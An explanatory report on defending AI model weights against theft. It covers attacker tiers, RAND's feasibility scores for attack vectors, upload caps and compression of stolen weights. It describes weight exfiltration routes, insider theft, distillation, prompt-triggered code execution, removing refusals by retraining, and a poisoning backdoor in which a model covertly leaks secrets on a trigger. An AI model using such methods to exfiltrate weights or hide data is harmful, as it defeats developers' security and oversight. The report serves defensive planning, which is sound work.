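# Attack surfaces of AI model weights and what they change about attacker tiers

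## What attacker tiers assume, and how model weights differ from other secrets

An attacker tier is a class of attackers with roughly the same people, money, time, skill and existing access. Security planners rank these tiers, usually from amateurs up to the intelligence services of the strongest states, then choose the highest tier they intend to stop and build their defences to that standard. AI developers now apply this method to model weights, the numbers a model learned in training. The weights and the model's architecture (the design that fixes how the numbers combine) are together enough to run the model.

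A widely used scale from RAND (2024), a US research institute, sorts attackers into five operational capacities (OC1 to OC5) and pairs each with a security level (SL1 to SL5). The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI similarly requires providers to specify which threat actors their security measures are meant to stop, according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) relays a Financial Times story of December 4 that, citing two unnamed people, puts both companies at or just below level 3, enough to keep out crime syndicates but not a government's skilled hackers.

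Any such rating depends on an earlier judgement about which attackers can carry out which attacks. If planners assume that only states can steal weights in a certain way, but a criminal group or a customer with a credit card can do it too, a developer at level 3 is exposed to people it believed it had shut out. The decisive tier for the defender is the lowest attacker tier that can obtain the weights, or an adequate substitute, given the developer's present defences.

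### What a tier is for

The Defense Science Board, a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense, observed in *Resilient Military Systems and the Advanced Cyber Threat* (2013) that tests can reveal weaknesses in a system but cannot prove that it has none. The Board concluded that the Pentagon should aim for a threshold of "good enough" and accept the remaining uncertainty. It considered protecting every military system from the most advanced attackers neither feasible nor affordable. It proposed holding only selected forces to the top standard, such as 20 aircraft picked by tail number from a fleet of hundreds.

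In the interview *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), RAND's lead author made a similar point in terms of cost. Nevo said that perfect security does not exist, but that each further investment raises the resources an attacker needs and so reduces the number of organisations that could succeed. A planner can use a tier to decide when to stop spending.

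Planners also use it to decide which attacks to ignore. The 2012 *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments* from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) allows an organisation to drop an attack from consideration if it has identified no adversary with the necessary capability. This is sensible, but if planners assign an attack to too high a tier, everyone who defends against a lower tier will leave it out of their plans.

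### Two inherited schemes

The Defense Science Board divided attackers into six tiers by skill and breadth of resources, and assigned a different strategy to each pair of tiers.

| Tier | Attackers | The Board's strategy |
|---|---|---|
| I | People who rely on malicious code and plans that others developed | Defend: well-executed defences can work |
| II | More experienced people who build their own tools from publicly known flaws | As for Tier I |
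| III | Attackers who find and use unknown malicious code, often to steal data and sell it | Defend, and also prepare to manage the consequences |
| IV | Organised, well-funded criminal or state teams that discover new flaws | As for Tier III |
| V | States that plant flaws in commercial products during design, manufacture or delivery | Deter: full defence is impossible |
| VI | States that combine hacking with all their other military and intelligence means, and do so at scale | As for Tier V |

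Attackers in Tiers I and II use publicly known flaws, those in Tiers III and IV discover new ones, and those in Tiers V and VI create flaws where none existed. The money and time an attacker needs depend on which of these it does. The Board thought that attackers in Tiers V and VI could spend billions of dollars and several years on creating flaws, and that only a few countries, including the United States, China and Russia, were in those tiers.

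The tiers are less distinct than the table suggests, for two reasons the Board gives. Strong attackers prefer the crudest method that will work, partly to hide among ordinary attacks, so defenders can infer little from a crude break-in about who is behind it. States also employ outsiders as proxies, which gives those outsiders access to capabilities above their own tier. Even the most basic tiers were a concern, because military red teams, which play the attacker in exercises, invariably got into Defense Department networks with Tier I and II methods.

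NIST took a different approach. It rates an adversary's capability on a five-step scale from very low to very high, with optional numbers from 0 to 100, and looks at three things: expertise, resources, and opportunities to mount successful attacks. An adversary at the bottom has very limited amounts of each. One at the top is very sophisticated and well resourced, and can generate opportunities for continuous and coordinated attacks. What the adversary wants, and how persistently it pursues a particular organisation, go on two further scales for intent and targeting. A superpower with no interest in a small firm can therefore score high on capability and low on targeting. (Readers who compare the two documents should know that NIST also uses the word "tier", but for levels within the defending organisation.)

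Both schemes rank attackers, but neither ranking accounts for what they want to steal. The Board treated risk as a product of threat, vulnerability and consequence, and NIST has assessors examine vulnerabilities in a separate step, so the omission is not quite an oversight. But people tend to use the tier label alone. When they describe a system as safe from Tier IV, or from cybercriminals, they implicitly assume an ordinary target, perhaps a corporate database or a military network.

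The same attackers can fare very differently against different targets. The size of the secret matters because a thief can memorise a password but not a warehouse full of paper. Its daily use matters too, since a document kept in a safe is less exposed than a secret that has to do work for the public around the clock. Every person who must handle the secret could steal it, and an owner who keeps it on rented machines also has to trust the company that rents them out. A planner who uses an existing set of attacker tiers has to add these details about the target.

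### How weights differ

A language model turns text into numbers and combines them, in many steps, with billions of other numbers, called weights, to calculate a probability for each possible next word. Training adjusts the weights over an enormous amount of text until the predictions are good. The weights can then be stored in files like any other data.

Producing model weights costs far more than using them. RAND cites training cost estimates of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both from 2023, while processing a thousand tokens (word fragments, equivalent to about 750 words) costs less than half a cent. At that price, GPT-4's training budget would pay for more than 15 trillion tokens. A thief also needs the model's architecture, but RAND considers this a minor obstacle because the architecture is far less information than the weights, more people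 have to know it, an engineer could memorize it, and an attacker might infer it from the structure of the weights.

When someone uses a model through its developer's service, the developer can log the requests, refuse some of them and close the account. The developer can't do any of this with a copy running on a thief's own machines. Developers also train models to refuse dangerous requests, but anyone who holds the weights can train the refusals away. According to Nevo, the leak of Meta's Llama model in 2023 showed this in practice.

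The developer also cannot revoke a stolen copy. A bank can cancel a stolen card and an administrator can change a stolen password, because the owner controls the system that accepts them. Weights are valuable in themselves, and every copy works as well as the original. Stolen weapon designs, of which the Defense Science Board reported "staggering losses", are equally hard to recall, but the thief still has to build the weapon.

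RAND counts at least one, and arguably two, irreversible leaks of models that were among the most capable of their time: Llama and, in 2024, Miqu, from the French company Mistral. These cases are weak evidence about attackers. In an interview published by Rodriguez and Harris, Nevo said that Meta was giving Llama to almost anyone who asked and planned to release it openly. Miqu leaked through an employee of one of Mistral's customers after Mistral had, by its chief executive's account, distributed it quite freely. The cases show that a leak is permanent, but not how hard it would be to steal a model from a developer that was seriously trying to prevent it.

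Nevo said that whether the loss from a stolen model is temporary depends on what one fears. A better model usually follows within months, so in a race between countries a stolen model loses value as it ages, though it may still save the thief years. If the fear is that someone will use the model to do something terrible, a newer model elsewhere does not reduce that risk.

The permanence of a leak also weakens the two strategies that the Defense Science Board recommended where defence alone falls short. For Tiers III and IV, the Board wanted the military to manage the consequences of an attack, chiefly by keeping missions going despite the damage. A developer whose weights have leaked still has its own copy, so there is no interruption for backups to repair. For Tiers V and VI, the Board relied on deterrence, which depended on being able to trace an attack of existential scale to a state with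 much to lose. Companies cannot threaten retaliation, and quietly copying some files falls well short of that scale. The Board also noted that foreign spies in American networks were "almost never deterred". Developers therefore have to rely more on preventing the theft.

Developers sell a model's answers, customers expect those answers at any hour, and producing each one requires a computation with the weights. RAND therefore assumes that developers must keep leading models highly available online, which limits how far they can isolate the weights to prevent theft. But most work with a model needs only its outputs, so developers can keep the weights behind an interface that runs the model and returns only its outputs.

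### Which problems are new

Model weights have five attack surfaces that matter for ranking attackers. The files are so large that copying them out takes time and leaves traces in network traffic, so a developer can make theft harder by capping outbound data. Customers with query access can send a model inputs and use its outputs to infer some of its parameters (model extraction) or train an imitation (distillation). Researchers want broad access to models for experiments, and any researcher could abuse that access. Developers run weights on cloud servers and accelerators (specialised AI chips) that other companies may own or share. The training pipeline uses software, hardware and services from many suppliers, and an attacker can enter through any of them.

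The older schemes anticipated most of the attacks on this list. NIST's examples of attacks from 2012 include planting people in privileged positions, tampering with hardware on its way to the buyer, and breaking the isolation between customers of the same cloud. RAND expects most security experts to recognise the majority of its 38 attack vectors, the routes by which an attacker gets closer to the weights. It classes only five of them as specific to AI, and some of those, such as compromising the machine-learning supply chain, are variants of older attacks.

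Insiders are an old problem that model weights make worse. The Board's scheme places human agents in its top tier, Tier VI, as tools of states that use bribery and blackmail. It has no natural place for an employee who acts alone, with no budget and little hacking skill, but starts with inside access. NIST does better because it lists insiders as a separate source of threat and counts opportunity as part of capability. RAND puts lone insiders in OC3, alongside crime syndicates.

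Nevo used a calculation to show why the number of people with access matters. Suppose 50 employees can read the full weights, and the developer is 98% sure that each of them won't steal them. If their decisions are independent, the chance that nobody steals the weights is 0.98^50, or about 36%, so the chance that somebody does is nearly two in three. This isn't a forecast, because the 98% is an assumption and colleagues' decisions are surely not independent, but it shows how the overall risk of theft can be high even when each employee seems trustworthy.

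AI also changes supply-chain attacks mostly in degree. The Board placed them at Tier V. Its best example was a Soviet operation between 1976 and 1984, in which sixteen doctored IBM typewriters in US diplomatic buildings in Moscow and Leningrad transmitted nearly every keystroke to a nearby listening post. NIST already listed cheaper attacks, such as putting malware into popular free software and waiting to see who installs it. AI adds a particularly vulnerable target. In 2024 Nevo called machine-learning infrastructure "shockingly insecure", pointing to training tools with sprawling dependencies and to accelerator firmware, the chips' built-in software, which usually goes unaudited. The firmware problem also affects shared hardware, where the old worry about other users on the same server now extends to chips that outsiders have examined less.

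Model weights are larger than most valuable secrets, and their size favours the defender. The typewriters needed to send only small amounts of text, and a channel like that would be useless for the terabytes that RAND attributed to leading models in 2024. An attacker who is skilled enough to reach the weights may still lack the time or bandwidth to copy them out unnoticed, and neither inherited ranking accounts for that.

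Query access is the difference between model weights and other secrets that favours attackers. Someone can distil a model by querying it, without breaking into anything. NIST has a similar entry on smuggling data out through permitted channels such as email, but there the attacker compromises an internal system along the way. In September 2026, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026), three US agencies accused six China-based AI firms of large distillation campaigns against Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. Such firms have money and expertise, and would rank fairly high on any scale of attackers. NIST also treats opportunity as part of an adversary's capability, but here the developer sells that opportunity. Most of the experts RAND consulted agreed that the feasibility of the AI-specific attacks was substantially uncertain,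 so a planner has less evidence for assigning query access to a tier than for assigning bribery or stolen passwords.

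## Scoring attack routes against attacker tiers: the RAND framework

In RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights*, Nevo, Lahav and colleagues (2024) asked experts how likely each attacker tier was to succeed with each of 38 attack vectors, and used the answers to sort protective measures into security levels. The scores are the experts' estimates from May 2024 or earlier. RAND put an asterisk beside seven of the vectors, including all five that it classed as specific to AI, to warn that the nature of the attack could change very rapidly. The scores for those seven are the most likely to be out of date.

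### Five tiers and five levels

An operational capacity (OC) describes a single operation, so the same organisation can appear in more than one tier. A skilled hacker who sends out completely untargeted attacks counts as OC1. Nevo and colleagues estimate that the leading cyber powers can run more than 100 OC4 operations a year. These powers reserve OC5 operations for the few targets that matter most to them.

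| Tier | People and time | Budget | What they start with | Matching security level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateur attempts | One person with limited security expertise, several days | Up to $1,000 | Nothing | SL1: likely stops them |
| OC2: professional opportunistic efforts | One broadly capable person, several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal hacking infrastructure | SL2: likely stops most |
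| OC3: cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months | Up to $1 million | Major hacking infrastructure; insiders have far fewer resources but significant access | SL3: likely stops them |
| OC4: standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 people from several professions, a year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure, legal cover, the means to intercept communications | SL4: likely stops most |
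| OC5: top-priority operations by the strongest of these | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, several years | Up to $1 billion | Infrastructure and access that a state has built up over decades | SL5: "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most |

The figures are ceilings, so a group of six people with $300,000 belongs to OC3. The budget ceiling grows tenfold from OC1 to OC2, a hundredfold to OC3, tenfold to OC4 and a hundredfold to OC5. The tier names are only examples, and the definition takes precedence if the two conflict.

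RAND drew up a benchmark for each security level, listing the minimum measures that the level would probably require. SL1 consists largely of standard commercial products and practices such as multifactor authentication. SL2 applies the basics across the whole company without gaps and keeps the weights on servers rather than local devices. RAND left insiders out of the SL2 threat model, although it called them one of the biggest risks for a system at that level. SL3 adds an insider-threat programme, narrower software interfaces to the weights and two independent layers of security.

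SL4 calls for four layers and puts the most critical protections in hardware, because state attackers may know of many unpublished flaws in ordinary software. SL5 calls for eight layers and a network with no connection to the outside world, except where the model is serving users. Each level includes every measure from the levels below it. Nevo and colleagues judged in 2024 that nobody could yet reach SL5 and that reaching it would probably require help from the national security community. They offered the benchmarks as a rough calibration and warned against using them as a compliance standard.

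### How 38 vectors became a table of scores

The RAND researchers collected candidate attack vectors from the literature and from experts. They kept a vector if they found a successful real-world case, if most of the experts who commented on it thought it new but likely, or if several experts testified to real cases that had never become public. They included several of the AI-specific vectors because experts thought them likely, and a few advanced state techniques on testimony alone.

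The framework gives every vector a feasibility score for every tier. A score of 1 means a chance of success of up to 20%, 2 means 20–40%, 3 means 40–60%, 4 means 60–80% and 5 means more than 80%. This is the chance that one operation succeeds against one target. An operation succeeds if it brings the attacker closer to the weights, even if getting them would take further attacks. The target is an average technology company with SL1 protection, and if the vector consists of defeating a particular defence, the target has that defence too. Where attackers within a tier differ, the score is for whoever is best at the attack.

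RAND interviewed 32 people. Fourteen were senior staff at frontier AI companies, eight of them in information security. Six came from government national security work and six from the security industry. Four were independent AI experts who had worked at frontier organisations, and two specialised in insider threats. The experts first gave their own estimates, then commented on RAND's tentative scores and debated them at in-person workshops. Some offered ranges or remarks instead of numbers, so the published score is a rounded "center of mass" of opinion, not an average.

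A measure against a vector enters at the lowest security level whose matching attacker tier scores above 1 for that vector. The next table sorts all 38 vectors by the lowest tier that scores above 1.

| Category | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Compromising existing credentials | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Undermining the access control system | 0 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
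| Bypassing the main security system | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| AI-specific attacks | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 5 |
| Nontrivial access to data or networks | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Unauthorised physical access | 1 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 7 |
| Supply chain attacks | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Human intelligence (bribery, extortion, planted staff) | 0 | 0 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 5 |
| All vectors | 10 | 5 | 14 | 8 | 1 | 38 |

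Ten vectors are open even to amateurs, and eight of those involve familiar weaknesses such as outdated software, weak or exposed passwords and bad configuration. The largest group, 14 vectors, first becomes feasible at OC3, which helps to explain why SL3 is such a big step up from SL2. Nine vectors score 1 until OC4 or OC5, so a company that defends only against criminals may never have thought about them. (In RAND's text, the number out of reach of weaker attackers is given as eight in one place and about a dozen in another.)

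### From a score to a security level

The five AI-specific vectors are spread across the tiers more widely than most categories.

| AI-specific vector | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploiting existing flaws in the machine-learning stack (the software and hardware that train and run models) | 1 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Deliberately compromising the machine-learning supply chain | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
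| Prompt-triggered code execution (an input that makes a model run code against its owner's wishes) | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Model distillation | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Model extraction | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

For distillation, OC1 and OC2 score 1, which means a single attempt by an amateur or a lone professional has at most a 20% chance of success. OC3 and OC4 score 2 (20–40%), and OC5 scores 3 (40–60%). The score first passes 1 at OC3, so by RAND's rule measures against distillation belong in SL3. This matches the benchmarks, where a limit on the number of queries from one set of credentials first appears at SL3. A developer can therefore meet the SL2 benchmark without limiting queries.

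A one-point difference in a score can change which security level a measure belongs to. Extraction scores 1 for OC3 and 2 for OC4, so measures aimed at it are in SL4. If the experts had settled on 2 for OC3, every developer aiming for SL3 would need those measures. But RAND also considered how measures work together and revised the lists with experts over several rounds, so a measure may be at a different level than the scores alone would suggest.

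The rule also treats a score of 1 as safe enough to leave to a higher level, but that score covers a wide range of probabilities. A vector with a 2% chance of success per operation and one with a 20% chance would both score 1. If five operations of the same tier try each vector independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.98^5, or about 10%, for the first vector and 1 − 0.8^5, or about 67%, for the second. Nevo and colleagues noted that many attempts raise the overall likelihood of success, but the table doesn't include the expected number of attempts. A planner who expects repeated attempts should therefore not read a 1 as "infeasible".

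### What the scores leave open

The most important limit of the scores is that they describe an average company at SL1, while the decisive tier depends on a particular developer's defences. RAND published no second table for a company at SL3 or SL4, so the scores do not give the odds of an attack succeeding once a developer has added protections. In practice, they are most useful for deciding which protections to consider and in what order.

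A high score is also not the probability that the weights will be stolen. If a theft takes three steps, each with a 70% chance of success, the whole operation succeeds about 34% of the time (0.7^3), assuming the steps are independent and the attacker gets one try at each. But an attacker usually has several routes to choose from, and strong protection on one doesn't make up for a gap in another. RAND scored each vector in isolation and left combinations to the experts' general judgement about the levels.

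The scores combine ability with willingness. They estimate the chance that the weakness exists, that the attacker can exploit it, and that the attacker would choose to do so given the costs and risks. Armed break-in scores 2 for OC4 and 4 for OC5, while military takeover scores only 2 even for OC5. Every superpower has enough soldiers to enter a data centre, so politics must explain much of the low takeover score, and politics can change faster than technical skill. NIST's older scheme kept capability and intent on separate scales, and a planner revising RAND's scores would benefit from separating them again.

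It is hard to tell how certain any one score is, because most experts commented on only a minority of the vectors and the table gives each cell a single score with no range. For extraction, RAND reported opinions ranging from "very easy" to "obviously infeasible". A score that reflects the centre of mass of opinion can hide that split, so the extraction row, 1-1-1-2-3, looks as certain as the row for guessing passwords. The choice of experts also matters. Nearly half worked at the companies whose security was in question, and only six came from government national security work, where people would know the most about OC4 and OC5.

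Nevo and colleagues warned that the scores could be too low. Their national security interviewees said that the vast majority of the top state attacks they knew of had never become public, so a count of known cases would understate what states can do. States also reuse tools they have already built, so one more attack costs them much less than the tool's market price would suggest. Nevo and colleagues discarded claims that contradicted the evidence, such as a claim that a tier could not do something it had repeatedly done. This corrects some scores that would have been too low, but no comparable evidence can show that an attack is impossible.

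### Where the five attack surfaces fit

Very large files, query access, researchers' access, shared hardware and the training pipeline do not match RAND's nine categories neatly. Query access fits best because extraction and distillation have their own rows, and prompt-triggered code execution can also start with an ordinary input.

The table has no row for file size, although Nevo and colleagues assumed that size helps the defender. Size also limits what an attacker could steal through some of the vectors. Many experts thought that side channels (leaks such as a machine's power use or sound) were far too slow to carry a full set of weights, so the realistic danger in that row is the theft of something small, such as the key that decrypts them. Size is used for defense only in the security measures, for example in SL4's hardware-enforced limits on output. Because no row scores how hard it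 is to move terabytes out unnoticed, someone who reads only the table could conclude that an attacker who reaches the weights has effectively stolen them.

Researchers' access is missing from the list of vectors for a different reason, which is that RAND treats insiders as a kind of attacker. Most of the human intelligence vectors concern outsiders who work through other people, by bribing or threatening an employee or by planting a job candidate. A researcher who decides alone to copy the weights doesn't need any of these methods. The closest vector is additional, less secure copies of sensitive data, which includes copies that researchers make for their own work and scores 2 even for amateurs.

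Attacks on shared cloud and accelerator hardware fall under at least four rows: flaws in the machine-learning stack, side channels, the penetration of hardware security, and attacks through services and equipment that the developer uses. Their scores for OC3 are 4, 1, 1 and 4, respectively. Which tier threatens shared hardware therefore depends on the kind of attack.

Deliberate supply chain compromise of the training pipeline has its own row, and the general supply chain category covers it too. But RAND left out data poisoning, in which someone tampers with training data to change how a model behaves, because it seemed less likely to form part of a theft. RAND saw one exception, which is that poisoning a model that does security work, such as spotting malicious network traffic, could help a thief. It still put the integrity of models outside its scope, so a high security level doesn't guarantee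 that nobody has tampered with the model.

### Cumulative tiers and the mixed third tier

RAND defines its tiers as cumulative, so each tier has all the capacities of the tiers below it. The scores in each row of the table therefore never fall from left to right. Cumulative tiers make the scheme easy to use, because a company can tie a model's dangerous abilities to one number and a regulator can ask every company for the same number. The definition is also reasonable for ordinary hacking, where a state can do whatever a criminal can.

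It works less well for access. An insider starts inside the developer, while a foreign intelligence service has to get someone in. RAND scores planting a candidate at 3 for OC4, or roughly an even chance of success, yet under the definition, OC4 starts with the insider's position. For a developer aiming at SL4, the error is cautious because it leads to more protection against insiders.

The single scale works less well for attackers who are strong in one way and weak in others. RAND defines the first three tiers by people with information security skills. An AI company with hundreds of machine-learning engineers, plenty of chips and no hackers has no obvious place among them, yet it could be much better at distillation than a crime syndicate. Nevo and colleagues acknowledged that they had simplified, and advised readers to find the tier that best fits a particular threat and adjust their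 defences where the fit is poor. Query access may need a separate profile based on machine-learning skill and computing power instead of hacking skill.

OC3 raises a similar problem, because it contains both crime syndicates and insiders. RAND grouped them because stopping either takes a comparable investment, even though the measures overlap only in part. The SL3 benchmark therefore combines the measures against both. This grouping is sensible for budgeting, but it makes OC3 scores hard to interpret. For example, the score for direct physical access to sensitive systems rises from 1 at OC2 to 3 at OC3. Since each score describes the most capable attacker in the tier, the 3 might reflect a gang that can break in or an employee with a door pass, and the table doesn't show which.

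A developer can also be well defended against outside groups but not insiders, or the reverse. It might have excellent network defences but let fifty researchers read the weights, or it might restrict its staff tightly but run outdated software. It would not meet SL3 in either case. Anyone revising the framework could address this with a small change, by keeping OC3 as a budget category but scoring outside groups and insiders separately.

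### Where the experts disagreed

The experts' views varied little on familiar attacks such as digital intrusion, but widely on physical access, supply chains, human intelligence and unusual ways into networks. They disagreed especially about side channels and large stockpiles of zero-days. Across all vectors, they agreed much more about the weaker attackers (OC1 to OC3) than about OC4 and OC5.

The same pattern holds for the levels. Experts broadly agreed on the benchmarks for SL1 and SL2. Some wanted SL3 to be slightly stricter, others slightly looser, and others wanted a few measures added or removed. At SL4 and SL5, experts disagreed about what security can achieve at all. Their views ranged from thinking that the SL3 benchmark would be enough against every attacker, including the strongest states, to thinking that no system could ever be a significant hurdle to an OC5 operation.

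If the first group is right, most of the extra spending on SL4 and SL5 is wasted. If the second is right, SL5 cannot stop a top-priority state operation, and the only remaining choice is whether to build a model that such an operation must not get. Nevo and colleagues took a position between the two. The public record can't settle the question, because successful operations by the strongest states are the least likely to become public.

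The most controversial measures at the upper levels were those that would most harm productivity, collaboration and company culture. Experts argued over caps on the number of people with access and over limits on output. They also disagreed about which measures contribute most to security, even when they agreed on what the list should contain. They overwhelmingly agreed that everything depends on well-run basic security and that confidential computing was the next strategic step, although it was not ready for production in mid-2024.

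### The same tiers applied to a different secret

In July 2026, RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026) extended the scheme from model weights to the techniques and design know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper. It keeps OC1 to OC5 word for word and adds five security levels for insights to the existing levels for weights. A company might aim for level 4 for its weights and level 2 for its insights, so a claim to be "at level 3" now needs to specify whether it refers to weights or insights.

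Model weights are harder to steal because they are so large. An insight may fit into a few lines of code or a short conversation, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues observe that it lacks any natural "size defense". Attackers with the same people, money and time therefore need to take far less information. Surveillance of screens and rooms, which could at most help with one step in a theft of weights, becomes a major threat in itself when the target is an insight.

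The new report lists 44 vectors in the same nine categories and describes 38 as inherited and six as new. The inherited 38 differ from the 38 vectors of 2024. For example, distillation no longer has an entry, and the leakage of secrets through AI coding assistants now has one. One of the six new vectors is a form of data poisoning in which a tampered model behaves normally until a trigger leads it to copy sensitive information to a less secure place or hide it in its outputs. The report classes this vector as specific to insights, presumably because they are small enough to leak that way, but security staff at frontier AI companies now regard it as a real concern.

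The scoring changed as well. Twenty experts, half of them remote, took part in a workshop in May 2025 and rated feasibility on a binary scale. Their answers were aggregated and converted to a five-point scale. The resulting scores partly measure how many experts agree, whereas the 2024 scores stood for bands of probability, so a 4 may not mean the same thing in both reports.

The 2025 experts judged software supply chain compromise feasible at every tier, including OC1, because so much AI development depends on open-source software. In 2024, the vector for outside code that a developer builds into its own software scored 1 for OC1 and 2 for OC2. Part of the change may come from the different scoring method and the different target, since insights sit on many more machines than weights do. But if this kind of attack is also feasible for OC1 against weights, defenses against it belong in SL1,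 one level lower than the 2024 scores would put them. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found no similar change for hardware, where tampering still takes physical access or relationships with manufacturers that most amateurs lack.

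## Limiting outbound data so that large weight files cannot leave

An attacker who controls a server holding model weights still has to move them elsewhere, a step that RAND's feasibility scores leave out. The difficulty depends mostly on the size of the weight file, which is the number of parameters (the individual weights) times the storage each takes up, usually between half a byte and two bytes. Elon Musk has put xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4 at 3 trillion parameters, which comes to 1.5 TB at half a byte each and 3 TB at one byte. By comparison, a page of English text takes up about 3 KB, so someone who read ten pages of a model's answers every day would need about 90,000 years to receive 1 TB.

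Developers can exploit this difference by capping how much data may leave the servers. The cap works even if the attacker goes unnoticed and has compromised the servers. If the only cable out of a room can carry 100 GB a day, an attacker who controls every machine in the room can move out at most 100 GB a day. To enforce the cap, the defender only has to count bytes. *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, from the AI risk research institute MIRI, similarly distinguishes limits on the links between chips, which use only the amount and rate of traffic, from network taps, which usually collect its content.

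### From a blog post to a draft standard

The cap can't be lower than the amount of data the developer legitimately needs to send out. Ryan Greenblatt tried to estimate that amount in *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*, a 2024 blog post from the AI safety research group Redwood Research ("exfiltration" means moving stolen data out). He started from how developers split their spending between training a model and running it. If their best model generated vastly more text than it had seen in training, they would have done better to spend more on training. He therefore expected a top model's lifetime output to be at most ten to a hundred times its training text, and possibly much less.

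The Chinchilla scaling rule of thumb calls for about 20 tokens of training text per parameter. Under favourable assumptions, the number of tokens a model generates would then be in the same range as its number of parameters. Greenblatt concluded that total output probably wouldn't exceed the size of the model by more than a few orders of magnitude. He gave about a 25% chance that limits could cheaply force attackers to defeat the building's physical security, and about a 60% chance that restricting uploads and compressing answers would be a useful line of defence even without a strong guarantee. These are personal guesses, and Greenblatt said he was not a security expert. He named the ratio of output to model size as his main uncertainty.

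He also sketched how to build the cap. All cables would enter the data centre at a single point, where several independent devices would count the outgoing data. Even if every counter failed, the cables would be too slow to carry the weights out quickly. Staff would pass through scanners on their way out.

Anthropic put preliminary limits of this kind in place in May 2025, when it tightened security for Claude Opus 4. In March 2026, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues included such limits in a draft standard, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, written for a non-profit task force that wants AI companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. Under the draft, the weights stay in "weight enclaves", isolated groups of machines that each sit in a single building, inside a larger network with no connection to the outside world. Hardware caps the data that leaves each enclave, so that stealing the weights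 would take too long even if nobody noticed the theft. Any transfer too large for the cap has to travel on encrypted physical media.

The draft gives no figure for the cap but tells developers to calculate it from the size of their model and the attackers they expect. It states that the method assumes the model is much larger than the outputs that have to cross the boundary, and it requires other controls where that isn't true.

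This approach has considerable drawbacks. Training one model across several sites may become infeasible, because the sites would need to exchange more data than the cap allows. Thiergart and colleagues list this as an open question. The network also contains no systems that the public can reach, so the standard doesn't solve the problem of serving customers. They wrote it mainly for companies whose models are close to automating AI research, where a growing share of the value comes from internal use.

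### The defender's sum

RAND's benchmarks do contain numbers, though only as examples. One option at SL3 is to let approved researchers run any code they like on the weights, in an environment whose total output stays below 1% of the model's size per year. RAND suggests a quota of 1 GB per researcher per month and a hard limit of, for example, 50 accounts. (Its other options for staff, such as interfaces that return only a model's outputs, don't rely on a quota.)

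RAND also advises developers to assume that the effective size of the weights is at most a tenth of their actual size. Models still perform decently when each weight takes up only 4 bits, so a thief could take a compressed copy. Many models also consist of partly separate "experts", and a quarter of the weights might be enough to provide dangerous abilities.

For a 1 TB model, the discounted size is 100 GB. One researcher who used the whole 1 GB monthly quota to smuggle out weights would need 100 months, or more than eight years. Fifty accounts could move 50 GB a month and finish in two months. The time is the same whether 50 researchers conspire or one intruder takes over all their accounts, so the limit on the total matters more than the limit per person.

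RAND's examples of these limits conflict. A ceiling of 1% a year allows 10 GB for a 1 TB model. One account using its full quota of 1 GB a month would reach that ceiling in ten months, and 50 such accounts would send 600 GB a year, or 60 times the ceiling. RAND also describes an output channel of 400 KB an hour and says a researcher could read at most about 100 bits per second through it. But 400 KB an hour is about 890 bits, or 111 bytes, per second, so RAND probably wrote bits where it meant bytes.

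SL4 extends the limit to every continuous connection out of the place where the weights are stored and requires hardware to enforce it. RAND gives 5% of the model's size per year as an example and says that a more accurate threshold will take more research. One of two storage options for SL5 allows up to 50 GB a month to leave an isolated network, including on disks and paper.

| Limit, for a 1 TB model | Data out per year | Time to move 1 TB | Time to move 100 GB |
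|---|---|---|---|
| SL3 channel: 400 KB an hour | 3.5 GB | 285 years | 29 years |
| SL3 ceiling: 1% a year in total | 10 GB | 100 years | 10 years |
| One SL3 account: 1 GB a month | 12 GB | 83 years | 8 years |
| SL4 ceiling: 5% a year in total | 50 GB | 20 years | 2 years |
| 50 SL3 accounts: 50 GB a month | 600 GB | 20 months | 2 months |
| SL5 isolated network: 50 GB a month | 600 GB | 20 months | 2 months |

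The SL5 cap looks oddly loose compared with the SL4 cap. This is partly because SL5 includes the SL4 measures and also requires several people to review and approve anything that leaves the isolated network, which RAND expects to be rare. But 50 GB is also a fixed amount, so a 10 TB model would take ten times as long to move under the cap as a 1 TB model. To compare two developers' caps, a planner should first convert each into the time needed to move a discounted copy.

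### How small a useful copy can be

RAND's tenfold discount was a rough allowance. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) measured how much smaller a stolen copy could be and still be useful in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*. Companies already compress models to run them more cheaply, often to a half or a quarter of their size, but a compressed model in a commercial service has to run fast and be usable immediately. A thief can accept a copy that needs expensive repair before use.

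Brown and colleagues compressed Qwen2-1.5B, a small open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, to 1.15 bits per parameter. After repair, the copy scored 54.9% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, against 56.5% for the original. The repair used about 0.01% as much text as the original training. They call the compression sixteenfold, although 16 bits divided by 1.15 is closer to fourteen.

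The evidence for larger models is mixed. A copy of Qwen2-7B at about 1.5 bits per parameter scored 48.5%, against 70.5% for the original, though its repair used only a twentieth as much text as the smaller model's. The largest reduction, 160-fold for the much larger Llama-3-70B, is based on how closely the compressed numbers match the originals. Brown and colleagues lacked the resources to fully test what a Llama copy that small could still do.

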